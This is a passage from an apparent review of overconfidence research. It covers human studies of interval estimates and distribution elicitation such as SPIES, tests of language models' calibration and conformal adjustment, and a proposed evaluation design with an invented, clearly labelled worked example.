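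| Quantity | Participants | Coverage of SPIES intervals | Coverage of direct intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 88.35% | 73.79% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 116 | 73.91% | 29.17% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 334 | 76.91% | 54.34% |

The centres of the SPIES intervals were not significantly closer to the truth in any experiment. The intervals did better mainly because they were wider, averaging 31.8°F against 23.6°F in the first experiment and 36.3 years against 18.2 in the third.

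Width doesn't fully explain why SPIES intervals contained the truth more often than direct intervals. In the first experiment, people also gave their 5% and 95% quantiles as two separate answers. These intervals were slightly wider on average than the SPIES ones, at 33.2°F, but contained the truth no more often than direct intervals did. Their widths also varied almost twice as much as those of the SPIES intervals. Very wide intervals can't make up for the misses of very narrow ones, so SPIES may have helped partly by making people's widths more even.

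The two temperature experiments are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because the correct answers were near the middle of the scale. In the second experiment, Haran and colleagues gave some people a range of about 100°F and others one of about 200°F, but both were centred on 34.5°F, and the actual temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F. A participant who knew nothing about Washington's weather could have done well by putting most of her probability in the middle. Everyone in each experiment was also predicting nearly the same temperature, so even a large sample tested people on little more than one question.

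The third experiment avoided both problems. People estimated the election years of 16 presidents, spread over the whole twentieth century, and both formats allowed only years from 1900 to 1999. SPIES still raised coverage by 23 percentage points, though coverage remained 13 points short of 90%. The SPIES intervals were also wider, so whether they had the better interval score depends on how far the intervals in each format missed by. If the average miss was the same in both formats, SPIES would score better as long as that miss was more than about four years.

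Haran and colleagues also tested whether SPIES changes how people think or only how they answer. Each participant gave direct intervals for eight presidents and used SPIES for the other eight. Direct intervals averaged 15.57 years when people gave them first and 20.77 years when people gave them after SPIES. Haran and colleagues concluded that SPIES had led people to consider a wider range of values.

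### Whether building a distribution makes people less sure

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, tested whether SPIES really makes people less confident. Haran and colleagues had measured confidence differently in the two conditions of their main comparison, calculating one set of intervals from SPIES and asking people for the other set directly. People who see a row of bins may also feel they should put something in most of them, even bins they consider impossible.

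Putting small probabilities on unlikely bins can widen an interval a lot. Suppose someone believes that the answer lies in one of three bins, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Her 90% interval is 2.6 bins wide. If she gives 2% to each of five other bins and shrinks the first three in proportion, the interval grows to 3 bins. If she gives those five bins 4% each, it grows to 5.5 bins.

Hu and Simmons therefore measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In most of their ten preregistered studies, participants first made a best guess, such as how many points an American football team would score. Some then gave a belief distribution, and others gave a 90% interval or did nothing more. Finally, everyone rated their confidence and stated the probability that their guess was close to the truth, for example within five points.

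Building a distribution usually made people slightly more confident. In the second study, it raised the stated probability by about 4 percentage points compared with doing nothing. This made overconfidence worse, because people in that study thought they had, on average, a 60.5% chance of being within five points, and only 37.7% were. The effect was similar when people built the distribution before making their guess. One study, with 1,213 participants, found no effect, and no study found a significant decrease in confidence.

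Assigning probabilities seems to have caused the increase, since people who only ticked the outcomes they thought possible did not become significantly more confident. Most participants put most of their probability close to their guess, which may have convinced them that they had been right. The carry-over effect can't be an artefact of different measures, because Haran and colleagues used direct intervals on both sides of the comparison. However, Hu and Simmons could not replicate the effect in what they describe as a cleaner test.

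They found signs of padding too. In two studies, some participants ticked the possible outcomes and then built a distribution. More than 60% of them gave some probability to outcomes they had just left unticked. But Haran and colleagues' second experiment suggests that people don't simply fill whatever bins they see. When the range doubled and the bins stayed 10°F wide, people used about the same number of bins, and their intervals averaged 33.5°F instead of 33.4°F. Each group had only about two dozen people, so this evidence is limited.

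The two sets of results are compatible because someone can give more probability both to values near her guess and to distant values. In most of the studies where Hu and Simmons could compare widths, the intervals from belief distributions were wider than direct ones, as Haran and colleagues had found. SPIES can therefore produce better-calibrated intervals without making people less sure of their best guesses. For measurement, the main question is whether the extra width reflects real doubt.

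Hu and Simmons think intervals are a poor measure of confidence in any case. In their second study, people could bet a 20-cent bonus on being within five points. Their willingness to bet correlated .28 with their stated confidence, but only −.05 with the width of intervals they gave directly and −.11 with the width of intervals derived from their distributions. This is a reason not to rely on width alone. But the bet concerned the middle of the distribution, and a 90% interval mostly measures the tails. A bet on an unlikely outcome would have been a fairer test.

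### People who know that they don't know

If asking for two bounds were the only reason people's intervals are too narrow, overprecision should disappear when people report whole distributions. Soll and colleagues tested this with questions about randomly chosen people, homes and days in American cities, for which the researchers knew the true distributions. Participants set the length of a bar for each bin, and the researchers converted the lengths into probabilities.

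Soll and colleagues measured overprecision without calculating any intervals. They ranked the bins by the judge's probabilities and compared the stated probability of the likeliest bin with its true share, then did the same for the two likeliest bins together, and so on:

Overprecision = average over k of (stated probability of the k likeliest bins − their true share)

With N bins, k runs from 1 to N − 1. In their example, a judge gives a 38% chance that a random Boston Marathon runner took between five and six hours, but only 7.8% of runners did. The gap is 30.2 points for this bin and 26.5 points for the judge's two likeliest bins together. The gap averages 25.8 points over four steps.

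In the first experiment, 594 people were overprecise by about 10 points on average. Telling some of them the median helped them centre their distributions but didn't make the distributions narrower. In the second experiment, some people learned the most common category for three questions but not for the next three. They didn't spread their probabilities more widely when the help stopped.

In their third experiment, Soll and colleagues looked for the cause. They asked one group what share of a city's workers fell into the most common category of commuting time, whichever it was. They asked another group to pick the most common category and state the chance that a random worker was in it. The second answer should be lower unless the person is certain they picked the right category.

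Across all topics, the first group's answers averaged 42.4%, close to the true 41.0%. The second group's averaged 41.0%, but the categories they picked held only 28.0% of cases. People had a good idea of how concentrated the distributions were, but on average they made almost no allowance for the chance that they had picked the wrong category.

They were aware of this possibility, though. When Soll and colleagues asked people how confident they were about the most common category, those who were "not at all confident" gave answers 14 points lower in the second group than in the first. But those who were "extremely confident" gave answers 15 points higher, even though doubt can only lower the probability. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should combine them.

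Suppose a judge thinks that the most common category holds 40% of workers and is 60% sure that she has picked it. If she is wrong, her category holds 20%. The correct probability for her category is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 32%. Averaging her 60% confidence with the 40% share would give 50%.

### Narrow intervals as informative guesses

Another objection is that people who give narrow intervals may not be stating their beliefs at all. If a friend asks how long a journey takes, "between three hours and five days" is almost certainly true but useless. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, argue that people who are unsure of an answer aim for the best trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In their theory, a guess has an expected value of

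Value = (probability that the guess is true) × J^(share of possible answers it rules out)

J is a number that measures how much the speaker cares about being informative. At J = 1, only truth matters.

They have also applied the theory to intervals. The student gives probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% to quiz scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, out of 11 possible scores. With J = 10, the range from 3 to 7 has a value of 1 × 10^(6/11) = 3.5, and a single score of 5 has a value of 0.4 × 10^(10/11) = 3.2. The best guess is the range from 4 to 6, with a value of 0.8 × 10^(8/11) = 4.3. If she gives that range when an evaluator asks for a 90% interval, she will look overprecise even if her beliefs are perfectly calibrated, because she thinks the range has only an 80% chance of containing her score.

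The theory explains format dependence well. A narrower interval rules out more answers, which gives people a reason to sacrifice some accuracy when they produce one. They have no such reason when they judge a given interval, because "60% likely" rules out no more answers than "90% likely". It also explains why people have so little confidence in their own 90% intervals, and why those intervals hardly change with the level requested. If people treat the question as a request for a useful guess, they may ignore the percentage.

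Informativeness doesn't explain the overprecision that remains when people assign probabilities to every possible answer. Moore and Healy paid participants for accurate probabilities, as did Soll and colleagues, and both still found overprecision. In Haran and colleagues' third experiment, coverage was 36 points too low for direct intervals and 13 points too low for SPIES. Even if informativeness accounts for the whole difference between the formats, it leaves those 13 points unexplained.

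A direct test would be to pay people by the interval score, which rewards honesty. If Dorst and Mandelkern are right, people should then give much wider intervals. Until someone runs this test, low coverage in direct intervals is good evidence that the intervals are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the beliefs behind them are too narrow.

### Running SPIES on a language model

Nobody seems to have published a test of SPIES on a language model. Studies of models' numerical estimates, such as *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), usually ask for intervals. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (2025) found that the width of models' intervals was unrelated to the confidence level given in the prompt, much as Teigen and Jørgensen had found in people. Epstein and colleagues used a procedure similar to the SPIES algorithm, but they took the distribution from token probabilities rather than from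 the model's stated answers.

In the closest work, models give probabilities over a list of answers. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), a model names all the answers it considers possible and gives each a probability, with "None of the above" for the rest. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that distributions of this kind lowered Brier scores and ECE on several sets of questions, especially for smaller models. But on olympiad mathematics problems, one small model, Qwen3-4B, did worse on both measures than when it simply stated its confidence. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports uneven benefits from another variant, in which a model gives five estimates of a probability and weights that add up to 1.

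To run SPIES itself, an evaluator first has to choose the range. A range that leaves out the truth makes the correct answer impossible to give. Haran and colleagues' example is an online calculator from Freddie Mac, an American mortgage company, which rejected any forecast that house prices would fall, as they did from 2007 to 2010. A range centred on the truth gives the answer away. For questions of one kind, such as the populations of countries, the evaluator can use the range of the whole set for every question, which reveals nothing about any particular country. For mixed questions, the evaluator can shift each range at random and add an open-ended bin at each end. Letting the model choose the range is riskier, because an overprecise model may choose one that is too narrow.

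An interval that reaches into an open-ended bin has no definite end. Haran and colleagues treated such bins as 10°F wide. An evaluator can avoid assuming a width by numbering the bins 1, 2, 3 and so on, then scoring them directly with the version of the CRPS that sums over whole numbers. A judge who gives every bin the same probability is a useful baseline.

Bin width also affects the answers. In Haran and colleagues' second experiment, people who saw twice as many bins used only 1.5 times as many, so finer bins led to narrower intervals. The evaluator can ask the same question with wide bins and with narrow ones, then check whether the probabilities in the narrow bins add up to those in the wide bins. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the bins should have equal widths on a logarithmic scale.

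A model writes its probabilities one after another, so the first ones limit how much is left for the last. Listing the bins from low to high in half the trials and from high to low in the other half would reveal any effect of order. The evaluator could also ask about each bin in a separate conversation. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) cites a study in which asking for probabilities separately and then rescaling them worked better than asking for them together, though the task was to estimate the parameters of a Bayesian network.

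Separate answers will often not add up to 100%, as happened when models judged the options of multiple-choice questions one at a time. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), a study of survey answers, handles this by asking three times, rescaling any distribution with the wrong total, discarding invalid answers and averaging the rest. After rescaling, the interval is unaffected if the model overstated every bin by the same factor, but too wide if it overstated every bin by the same number of percentage points. The evaluator should therefore report the original totals.

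Averaging repeated answers also widens the distribution, because the centre moves from one answer to the next:

Variance of the average distribution = average variance of the single distributions + variance of their means

If each answer is a distribution with a standard deviation of 3, and the answers' means vary with a standard deviation of 4, the average distribution has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. This average may be well calibrated even though every single answer is overprecise. A user who asks once gets a single answer, so the evaluator should report coverage for single answers as well as for the average.

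Unlike people in such experiments, language models can answer the same question in several formats without remembering their earlier answers. An evaluator could ask for a 90% interval in one conversation, the two quantiles in another and SPIES in a third. In a fourth, the evaluator could ask the model to judge the interval from the first without saying where it came from, because models tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own. To test for carry-over, the evaluator could ask for SPIES and then a direct interval in one conversation, and reverse the order in another.

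## What language models' intervals have shown

Most tests of language models' intervals have found coverage far below the nominal level, but in one of the newest, five of six models came close to it. The same model can do well in one test and badly in another. Overprecision depends on the model, but also on the quantity being estimated and probably on the wording of the question.

### Tests from late 2026

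Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked six models to predict the results of economic experiments from plans the researchers had registered beforehand. The questions covered 1,459 effects from 36 papers published in 2026, and each model answered only about papers published after its reported knowledge cut-off. For each effect, the models gave a mean and several quantiles, including the 10% and 90%, which bound an 80% interval. Coverage was 65.3% for GPT-5.1 and between 74.7% and 82.9% for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Only GPT-5.1's coverage differed significantly from 80%.

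The evidence is weaker than it would be from 1,459 independent questions, because effects from the same paper tend to fall inside or outside the intervals together. GPT-6 Astra's results come from only 21 papers, so the test could easily have missed a five-point shortfall in coverage. Good coverage is also easier to achieve for experimental effects, because most are small when measured in standard deviations of the outcome. A judge who gave every effect the same interval, one containing the middle 80% of past effects, would have roughly the right coverage without knowing anything about the particular experiment.

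Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, had DeepSeek V4 Pro forecast how planned changes to a machine-learning program would affect its results on 24 tasks. The model's 80% intervals contained the outcome only 51.4% of the time. When the researchers added a card explaining why the change should work, the intervals became 21% wider but contained the outcome only 49.3% of the time.

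*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) gives results for regression coefficients, which measure how strongly an outcome depends on each of several factors. On diabetes data, 90% intervals from a Claude model and two Gemini models contained eight or nine of the ten true coefficients. On breast cancer data, they contained between one and four of ten. If a model's beliefs are calibrated and normally distributed, half of its errors should exceed 0.67 times its stated standard deviation. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the cancer data, half exceeded 4.59 times, so its standard deviations were about seven times too small.

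### Four earlier tests

QuantSightBench (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) tested 11 models on questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' knowledge cut-offs. In the main setting, the models could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% interval.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, also from April 2026, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked 11 models for 95% intervals on 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The researchers calculated the correct answers from raw data, so most would not appear in any published text.

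FermiEval, which Epstein and colleagues released in October 2025, uses questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The researchers tested three small commercial models on 500 such questions.

The oldest of the four is *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, from April 2025. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, both now long out of date, nearly 7,000 questions about finance, medicine and general knowledge.

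| Test | Models | Nominal level | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vivalt | Six, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra | 80% | 65.3% to 82.9% |
| Ning and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 51.4% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Eleven, including Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven, including GPT-5.2 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Epstein and colleagues | Three small models | 99% | About 65% on average |
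| Bahaj and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini | 95% | 6% to 80% |

The use of newer models doesn't fully explain why coverage was better in Vivalt's test than on QuantSightBench. Both tests included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.1's coverage was about 15 points below the nominal level in both. Claude Opus 4.6's was 16 points below on QuantSightBench but at most about 5 points below in Vivalt's test.

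The wording of the question may explain part of the very low coverage that Hobor and colleagues found. In their example prompt, they ask for a "95% confidence interval", a term that statisticians normally use for sampling error, the amount by which a survey result may differ by chance from the figure for the whole population. If 30% of 500 respondents smoke, this interval runs from about 26% to 34%. A model that guesses 30% and gives that range may be answering a question about sampling error sensibly, even though its guess could easily be 15 points off. Vivalt, by contrast, told the models to allow for both sampling error and their uncertainty about the effect. Testing the same models on the same questions with both wordings would show how much the wording matters.

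Wording can't explain everything, because many intervals were also in the wrong place. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%.

### Does width follow the stated level?

A calibrated judge gives wider intervals at higher nominal levels. If its belief is normally distributed, its 95% interval is 2.3 times as wide as its 60% interval. Bahaj and colleagues found hardly any difference in coverage between the two levels. On the medical questions, GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer 60.4% of the time at the 60% level and 60.3% of the time at the 95% level. An evaluator who tested only the 60% level would have called the model well calibrated.

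The lack of correlation between interval width and nominal level in Bahaj and colleagues' data is weaker evidence than the flat coverage. The answers to their questions ranged up to nearly 10 trillion, so differences in width between questions could easily hide a doubling of width within each question. Some of the flatness may also be reasonable. One question asks how many doses of a typhoid vaccine doctors recommend, and a model that is 97% sure the answer is three, which is correct, can give the same interval at every level up to 95%.

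FermiEval produced a similar result at higher confidence levels. GPT-4o mini's coverage was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at the 95% level and 64% at the 99% level. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so these figures show no clear trend.

The newer models in QuantSightBench responded to the stated confidence level, though not enough. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave wider intervals as the level rose from 80% to 90% and 95%, but the gap between their coverage and the target grew each time. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the level out of the prompt, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

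### Does width follow the model's own error?

Intervals that are too narrow on average are still informative if the wider ones go with larger errors. Vivalt sorted each model's intervals into five groups by width and found that errors were generally larger in the groups with wider intervals. Readers can therefore use width, to some extent, to tell which forecasts to trust less.

Qin and Andriushchenko also report that interval width and error rise together for all 11 models, but their measure partly guarantees this result. They divided both the width of an interval and the error of its midpoint by the true value. Suppose a model gives the interval 50 to 150 for two quantities whose true values are 10 and 100. For the first quantity, the relative width is 10 and the relative error is 9. For the second, the relative width is 1 and the relative error is 0. Width and error appear to rise together,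 although the model gave the same interval both times. Dividing by the model's own median estimate would avoid most of this problem.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, found only a weak relationship between confidence and accuracy. They asked six older models for whole distributions instead of intervals, on 178 statistics about health, pay and company finance. Each model chose a type of distribution, such as a normal distribution, and its parameters. They compared the results with estimates based on just five random records from the underlying data. The models' best average CRPS (lower is better) was about the same as that of the five-record estimates for company finance, but 17% higher for health and more than twice as high for pay.

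In Bahaj and colleagues' experiment, the two old models gave wider intervals on harder subjects. Relative to the size of the numbers, intervals were widest for finance, where coverage was lowest, and narrowest for general knowledge, where coverage was highest. Yet the widths hardly changed with the confidence percentage in the prompt. This suggests that the problem lay partly in converting uncertainty into an interval at a given confidence level, and not only in too little uncertainty.

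Coverage can also be low when intervals are wide. Qin and Andriushchenko give Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example because it had 68.0% coverage and a poor interval score. But narrow intervals that miss by a lot would also produce a poor score, so the evaluator would have to report widths and penalties separately to show whether the model's intervals were wide or narrow.

### More reasoning

Many models let users choose how much the model reasons before answering. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that more reasoning generally improves coverage, while Hobor and colleagues conclude that it makes no consistent difference.

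| Coverage of 90% intervals on QuantSightBench | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not tested | 65.0% |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two of these figures is about 2 points, so only Claude Opus 4.5 clearly improved. Hobor and colleagues tested for an effect on coverage across all their reasoning models together, which can miss an improvement in a single model.

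The comparison between low and high effort also mixes effort with question difficulty. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner often ran out of tokens before answering, and it gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions. At high effort, it answered all of them. The questions it answered at low effort were apparently easier, which would make low effort look better than it was.

The type of question may also matter, because reasoning can help a model combine news reports into a forecast but can't supply a survey figure the model never learned. In Hobor and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5's median error stayed at about 23% of the true value at every level of effort. Across the reasoning models, more effort produced wider intervals without significantly better coverage. The explanation cards had a similar effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

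Bahaj and colleagues tried a simpler method, telling the models to reason step by step. On general knowledge, GPT-4o mini's average coverage rose from 68.0% to 80.5%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell slightly, from 59.4% to 58.3%. Many of these questions have one exact answer, so GPT-4o mini may have improved simply by getting more answers right.

### Why the intervals may be too narrow

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model sees its own belief distribution as if through a tunnel. In their theory, each time someone asks a question, the model perceives only a slice of the distribution. The slice holds a fixed share β of the probability, its position is random, and the model treats it as the whole. When asked for a 90% interval, the model leaves out 5% of the slice at each end, so its interval holds 90% of the slice. If the full distribution is calibrated, then on average

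Coverage = β × nominal level

With β = 0.65, coverage would be 58.5% at the 90% level, 61.8% at the 95% level and 64.4% at the 99% level, and it could not exceed 65% at any nominal level. GPT-4o mini's figures of 63%, 59% and 64% roughly fit this pattern.

But the theory fails at lower levels. GPT-4o mini's 60.3% coverage at the 95% level on medical questions implies that β is about 0.63. Its 60% intervals should then have contained the answer 38% of the time, but they contained it 60.4% of the time. A tunnel can explain why coverage stops rising near the top of the scale, but not why it is about the same at 60% and 95%.

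Epstein and colleagues also suggest that a model's written reasoning narrows its beliefs, because the model commits to one line of thought. They measure this narrowing by how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty in the model's next answer. But good reasoning should also reduce uncertainty. The reduction is an error only if it is larger than the gain in accuracy justifies, and their measure doesn't include accuracy.

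Don Moore, who helped define the three errors in 2008, offers a more general explanation in *Overprecision Is a Property of Thinking Systems* (2023). He argues that any thinking system, human or artificial, tends to be overprecise when it can be wrong in ways it hasn't identified, because it can widen its intervals only for the possible errors it has identified.

Suppose five independent sources of error affect a cost estimate, each with a standard deviation of 10, and a model accounts for only three. It will calculate a total standard deviation of √300, or 17.3, instead of the correct √500, or 22.4. Its 90% intervals will contain the true cost only about 80% of the time, even though it made no mistake about the three sources it included.

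This explains why narrow intervals are so common, but they aren't inevitable. A person or model that learns from experience how often it is wrong can add a margin for unknown errors without knowing what they are. Weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, gave 75% intervals that contained the true value about 75% of the time. The newer models in Vivalt's test may have learned to add a similar margin, or they may have known how large experimental effects usually are.

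### Conformal adjustment

An evaluator can also add such a margin from outside. Conformal adjustment uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider a model's intervals need to be. Epstein and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They collected the model's intervals for a set of calibration questions.
2. For each question, they measured how far the true answer lay outside the interval. If it lay inside, they recorded the distance to the nearest end as a negative number.
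3. They sorted these n distances from smallest to largest and took the one in position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the nominal level.
4. They moved both ends of every new interval outwards by that distance, or inwards if it was negative.

With 19 calibration questions and a nominal level of 90%, the position is 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. Answers in FermiEval are powers of ten, so if the 18th distance is 3, each end of the interval moves outward by three powers of ten, and an interval from 10⁴ to 10⁶ becomes one from 10¹ to 10⁹.

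The method works because, if the new question is of the same kind as the other 19, its distance is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions when all 20 distances are sorted. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, and in that case the widened interval contains the answer. This is true however good or bad the original intervals were.

Epstein and colleagues calibrated on 500 questions and tested on 500 others, and coverage rose to nearly the nominal level for all three models. They report that the interval score, where lower is better, fell by 54% at the 99% level. That figure matches the drop for GPT-4o mini alone, from 237.6 to 109.0. The average over the three models fell by 59%, from 292.7 to 118.8. At the 90% level the score improved by only 25%, because the penalty for missing by one power of ten is 20 points at that level and 200 points at the 99% level.

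Hobor and colleagues needed a different version because their quantities ranged from small percentages to numbers in the thousands, and no single margin would suit them all. They divided each error by the width of the model's interval, and found the right position in the sorted list of ratios in the same way. If q is the ratio in that position,

New interval = estimate ± q × old width

They found that q was typically between 2 and 5, and concluded that intervals must become two to five times wider. But the formula extends the new interval q old widths on each side of the estimate, which makes it 2q times as wide as the old one, or 4 to 10 times. For example, if q is 2, an estimate of 30% with an interval from 25% to 35% gets a new interval from 10% to 50%. If q is 5, the new interval runs from −20% to 80%, and the evaluator has to cut off the values below 0%.

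Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration questions for each combination of model and subject, but the guarantee requires at least 19 at the 95% level. With only 15, the formula would use the 16th smallest of 15 ratios, which doesn't exist.

### When the adjustment fails

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. This is true if all the questions are drawn at random from the same pool. It may not be true if the new question concerns another subject or a later period, or if the developer has updated the model since calibration.

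Even small changes to how a model runs can make conformal prediction fall short of its target coverage. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines the method on multiple-choice questions, where it produces a set of options instead of an interval. In one test, four small open models ran in a compressed form at a temperature of 0.5, with a target of 70% coverage. Coverage was within about 2 points of the target when calibration used the same settings, but fell short by 15 to 22 points on average, and by 21 to 31 points in the worst cases, when calibration used different settings.

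The guarantee also applies only to the average over all questions, so the adjusted intervals may still be too wide on easy questions and too narrow on hard ones.

Coverage after conformal adjustment does not measure a model's own overprecision, because the evaluator has used true answers to set the width of the intervals. If a model answered every FermiEval question with the single number 10⁶, conformal adjustment would still give it 90% coverage by adding a margin large enough to include nearly all the answers. Qin and Andriushchenko make a similar point, and designed their benchmark to test the intervals that models give unaided.

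The size of the adjustment still indicates how miscalibrated the model was, since a calibrated model would need almost none. An evaluator who wants to measure overprecision can report the original coverage and the factor by which the intervals had to grow, although misplaced centres also increase this factor. Someone who only needs reliable ranges can use the adjusted intervals, in which case the calibrated system is the model combined with the adjustment.

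### Other ways to read the model's doubt

Some methods for correcting intervals use no true answers and instead estimate uncertainty from other parts of the model's output. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the power of ten closest to the answer, given as one whole number, and looked up the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%, then selected numbers in order, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passed the nominal level. The interval ran from the smallest selected number to the largest.

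| Nominal level | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage from token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

By this measure, the model's uncertainty was considerably greater than its stated intervals implied. People show a similar gap between the intervals they produce and the probabilities they give when judging an interval. This is some evidence that narrow stated intervals come partly from the answer format. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt for stated intervals allowed brief reasoning, while the token probabilities came from an immediate answer. The wider intervals also weren't always better. At the 90% level, the interval score, where lower is better, rose from 27.9 to 33.3 because the extra width added more to the score than the avoided misses removed. At the 99% level, it fell from 237.6 to 191.0.

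Piskorz and colleagues read quantiles from the internal activity of Llama 2 7B, an open model, as it continued series of numbers. They measured coverage as the share of the model's own sampled answers, not of true values, that fell inside the intervals. Their 90% intervals had about 91% coverage on artificial series like those used in training. On real series from collections left out of training, coverage was 82.1%, and it was 67.7% when they trained only on artificial series. The method reduces the computation needed to measure how much a model's answers vary, but it can't correct overprecision in the answers themselves.

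Another approach is to ask the same question many times and merge the intervals, and the tunnel theory implies a particular way to do this. Under this theory, each request reveals a different slice of the model's full distribution, so the lower bounds vary. Epstein and colleagues prove that if the theory is right, the 5% quantile of many lower bounds from 90% intervals equals the true 5% quantile of the full distribution, whatever the value of β. Likewise, the 95% quantile of the upper bounds equals the true 95% quantile. They did not report an experiment that tests this.

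Bahaj and colleagues did merge repeated intervals, though in simpler ways. Averaging the bounds of three intervals from GPT-4o mini barely changed coverage on finance questions and lowered it on the other two subjects. Taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound helped more. On medical questions, coverage rose from about 60% to 71%, but it was 71% at both the 60% and 95% levels. The merged intervals were therefore too wide at the 60% level and still too narrow at the 95% level. More repetitions can only widen them, so the number of repetitions, not the nominal level, determines the coverage.

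These results also test the tunnel theory. If three slices have independent random positions, the range from the lowest bound to the highest should on average hold an extra (1 − β)/2 of the probability. For GPT-4o mini's 95% intervals, that implies merged coverage of 60% for finance, 79% for medicine and 82% for general knowledge. The actual figures were 36%, 71% and 76%. Repeated intervals missed together more often than the theory predicts, which suggests that the model's full distribution was misplaced or too narrow.

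Merging can help only if the answers vary from one request to the next. When Vivalt repeated her requests, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by 0.011 standard deviations on average, about a ninth of their average error.

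## Running all three measures on the same test

Most studies of language models measure only one of the three errors, and each uses its own questions, so they can't show whether a model that overestimates its scores also overplaces itself or gives intervals that are too narrow. To find out, an evaluator has to measure all three errors on the same test. Moore and Healy did this with people and trivia quizzes, and a similar design works for a language model.

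### Building the test

The evaluator needs many short sets of questions, for example 13 easy sets, 14 medium and 13 hard, with 20 questions in each. The evaluator should rate difficulty by other models' results, because sorting questions by the tested model's own answers would produce a hard–easy effect from luck alone. The evaluator also chooses a reference other, here a named rival model, which answers the same 800 questions with the same tools.

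For each set, the evaluator then does the following:

1. In a new conversation, the model sees three sample questions that don't count towards the score, and gives a probability to each score from 0 to 20 that it might get.
2. In another new conversation, it sees the same samples and gives probabilities for the rival's score.
3. In a third conversation, it answers the 20 questions, and the evaluator doesn't mention confidence.
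4. The evaluator makes two copies of the third conversation, asking for the model's own score again in one and the rival's in the other.

The estimates come from separate conversations because one answer can influence the next. In Hu and Simmons's study, for example, building a belief distribution made participants more confident. Copying the third conversation lets the evaluator ask both later questions without either affecting the other.

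To get a prediction of the rival's score, the evaluator could adapt the prompt from *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, which asks for a single predicted score and one of ten phrases from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". A phrase doesn't define an interval, so the evaluator would have to ask for the 21 probabilities instead of the phrase.

| Error | Model's answers | Actual scores | Calculation |
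| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overestimation | Distribution over own score | Own | Mean of the distribution − own score |
| Overplacement | Distributions over both scores | Own and rival's | (Own mean − rival's mean) − (own score − rival's score) |
| Overprecision | 90% interval from the distribution over own score | Own | 90% − share of intervals that contain own score |

The evaluator averages overestimation and overplacement over the 40 sets. The evaluator calculates all three measures twice, once with the estimates from before the questions and once with those from after.

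Scores are whole numbers, so few intervals contain exactly 90% of the probability. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, and forecasts its score accurately. The 5% and 95% quantiles of its forecast are 8 and 16, but the range from 8 to 16 contains 96% of the probability, so the model would wrongly look underprecise if its coverage were compared with 90%. The range from 9 to 15 contains 89%. It is better to use the range that comes closest to 90%, as Moore and Healy did, and to compare coverage with the probability the ranges actually contain.

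Also asking the model for the expected score as a single number would check whether its answer is consistent with the distribution it gave. Li, Hale and Moore, in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?* (2025), excluded 12 participants whose estimate of other people's average score was more than two points from the mean of the distribution they gave. With a model, keeping such cases and reporting how common they are would be more informative.

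### Two invented models

The numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B each take 40 sets of 20 questions, and each has a different rival.

| Average per set | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected own score | 14 | 11 |
| Actual own score | 12 | 12 |
| Expected rival's score | 13 | 13 |
| Actual rival's score | 15 | 10 |
| 90% intervals containing own score | 35 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
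| **Overestimation** | 14 − 12 = +2 | 11 − 12 = −1 |
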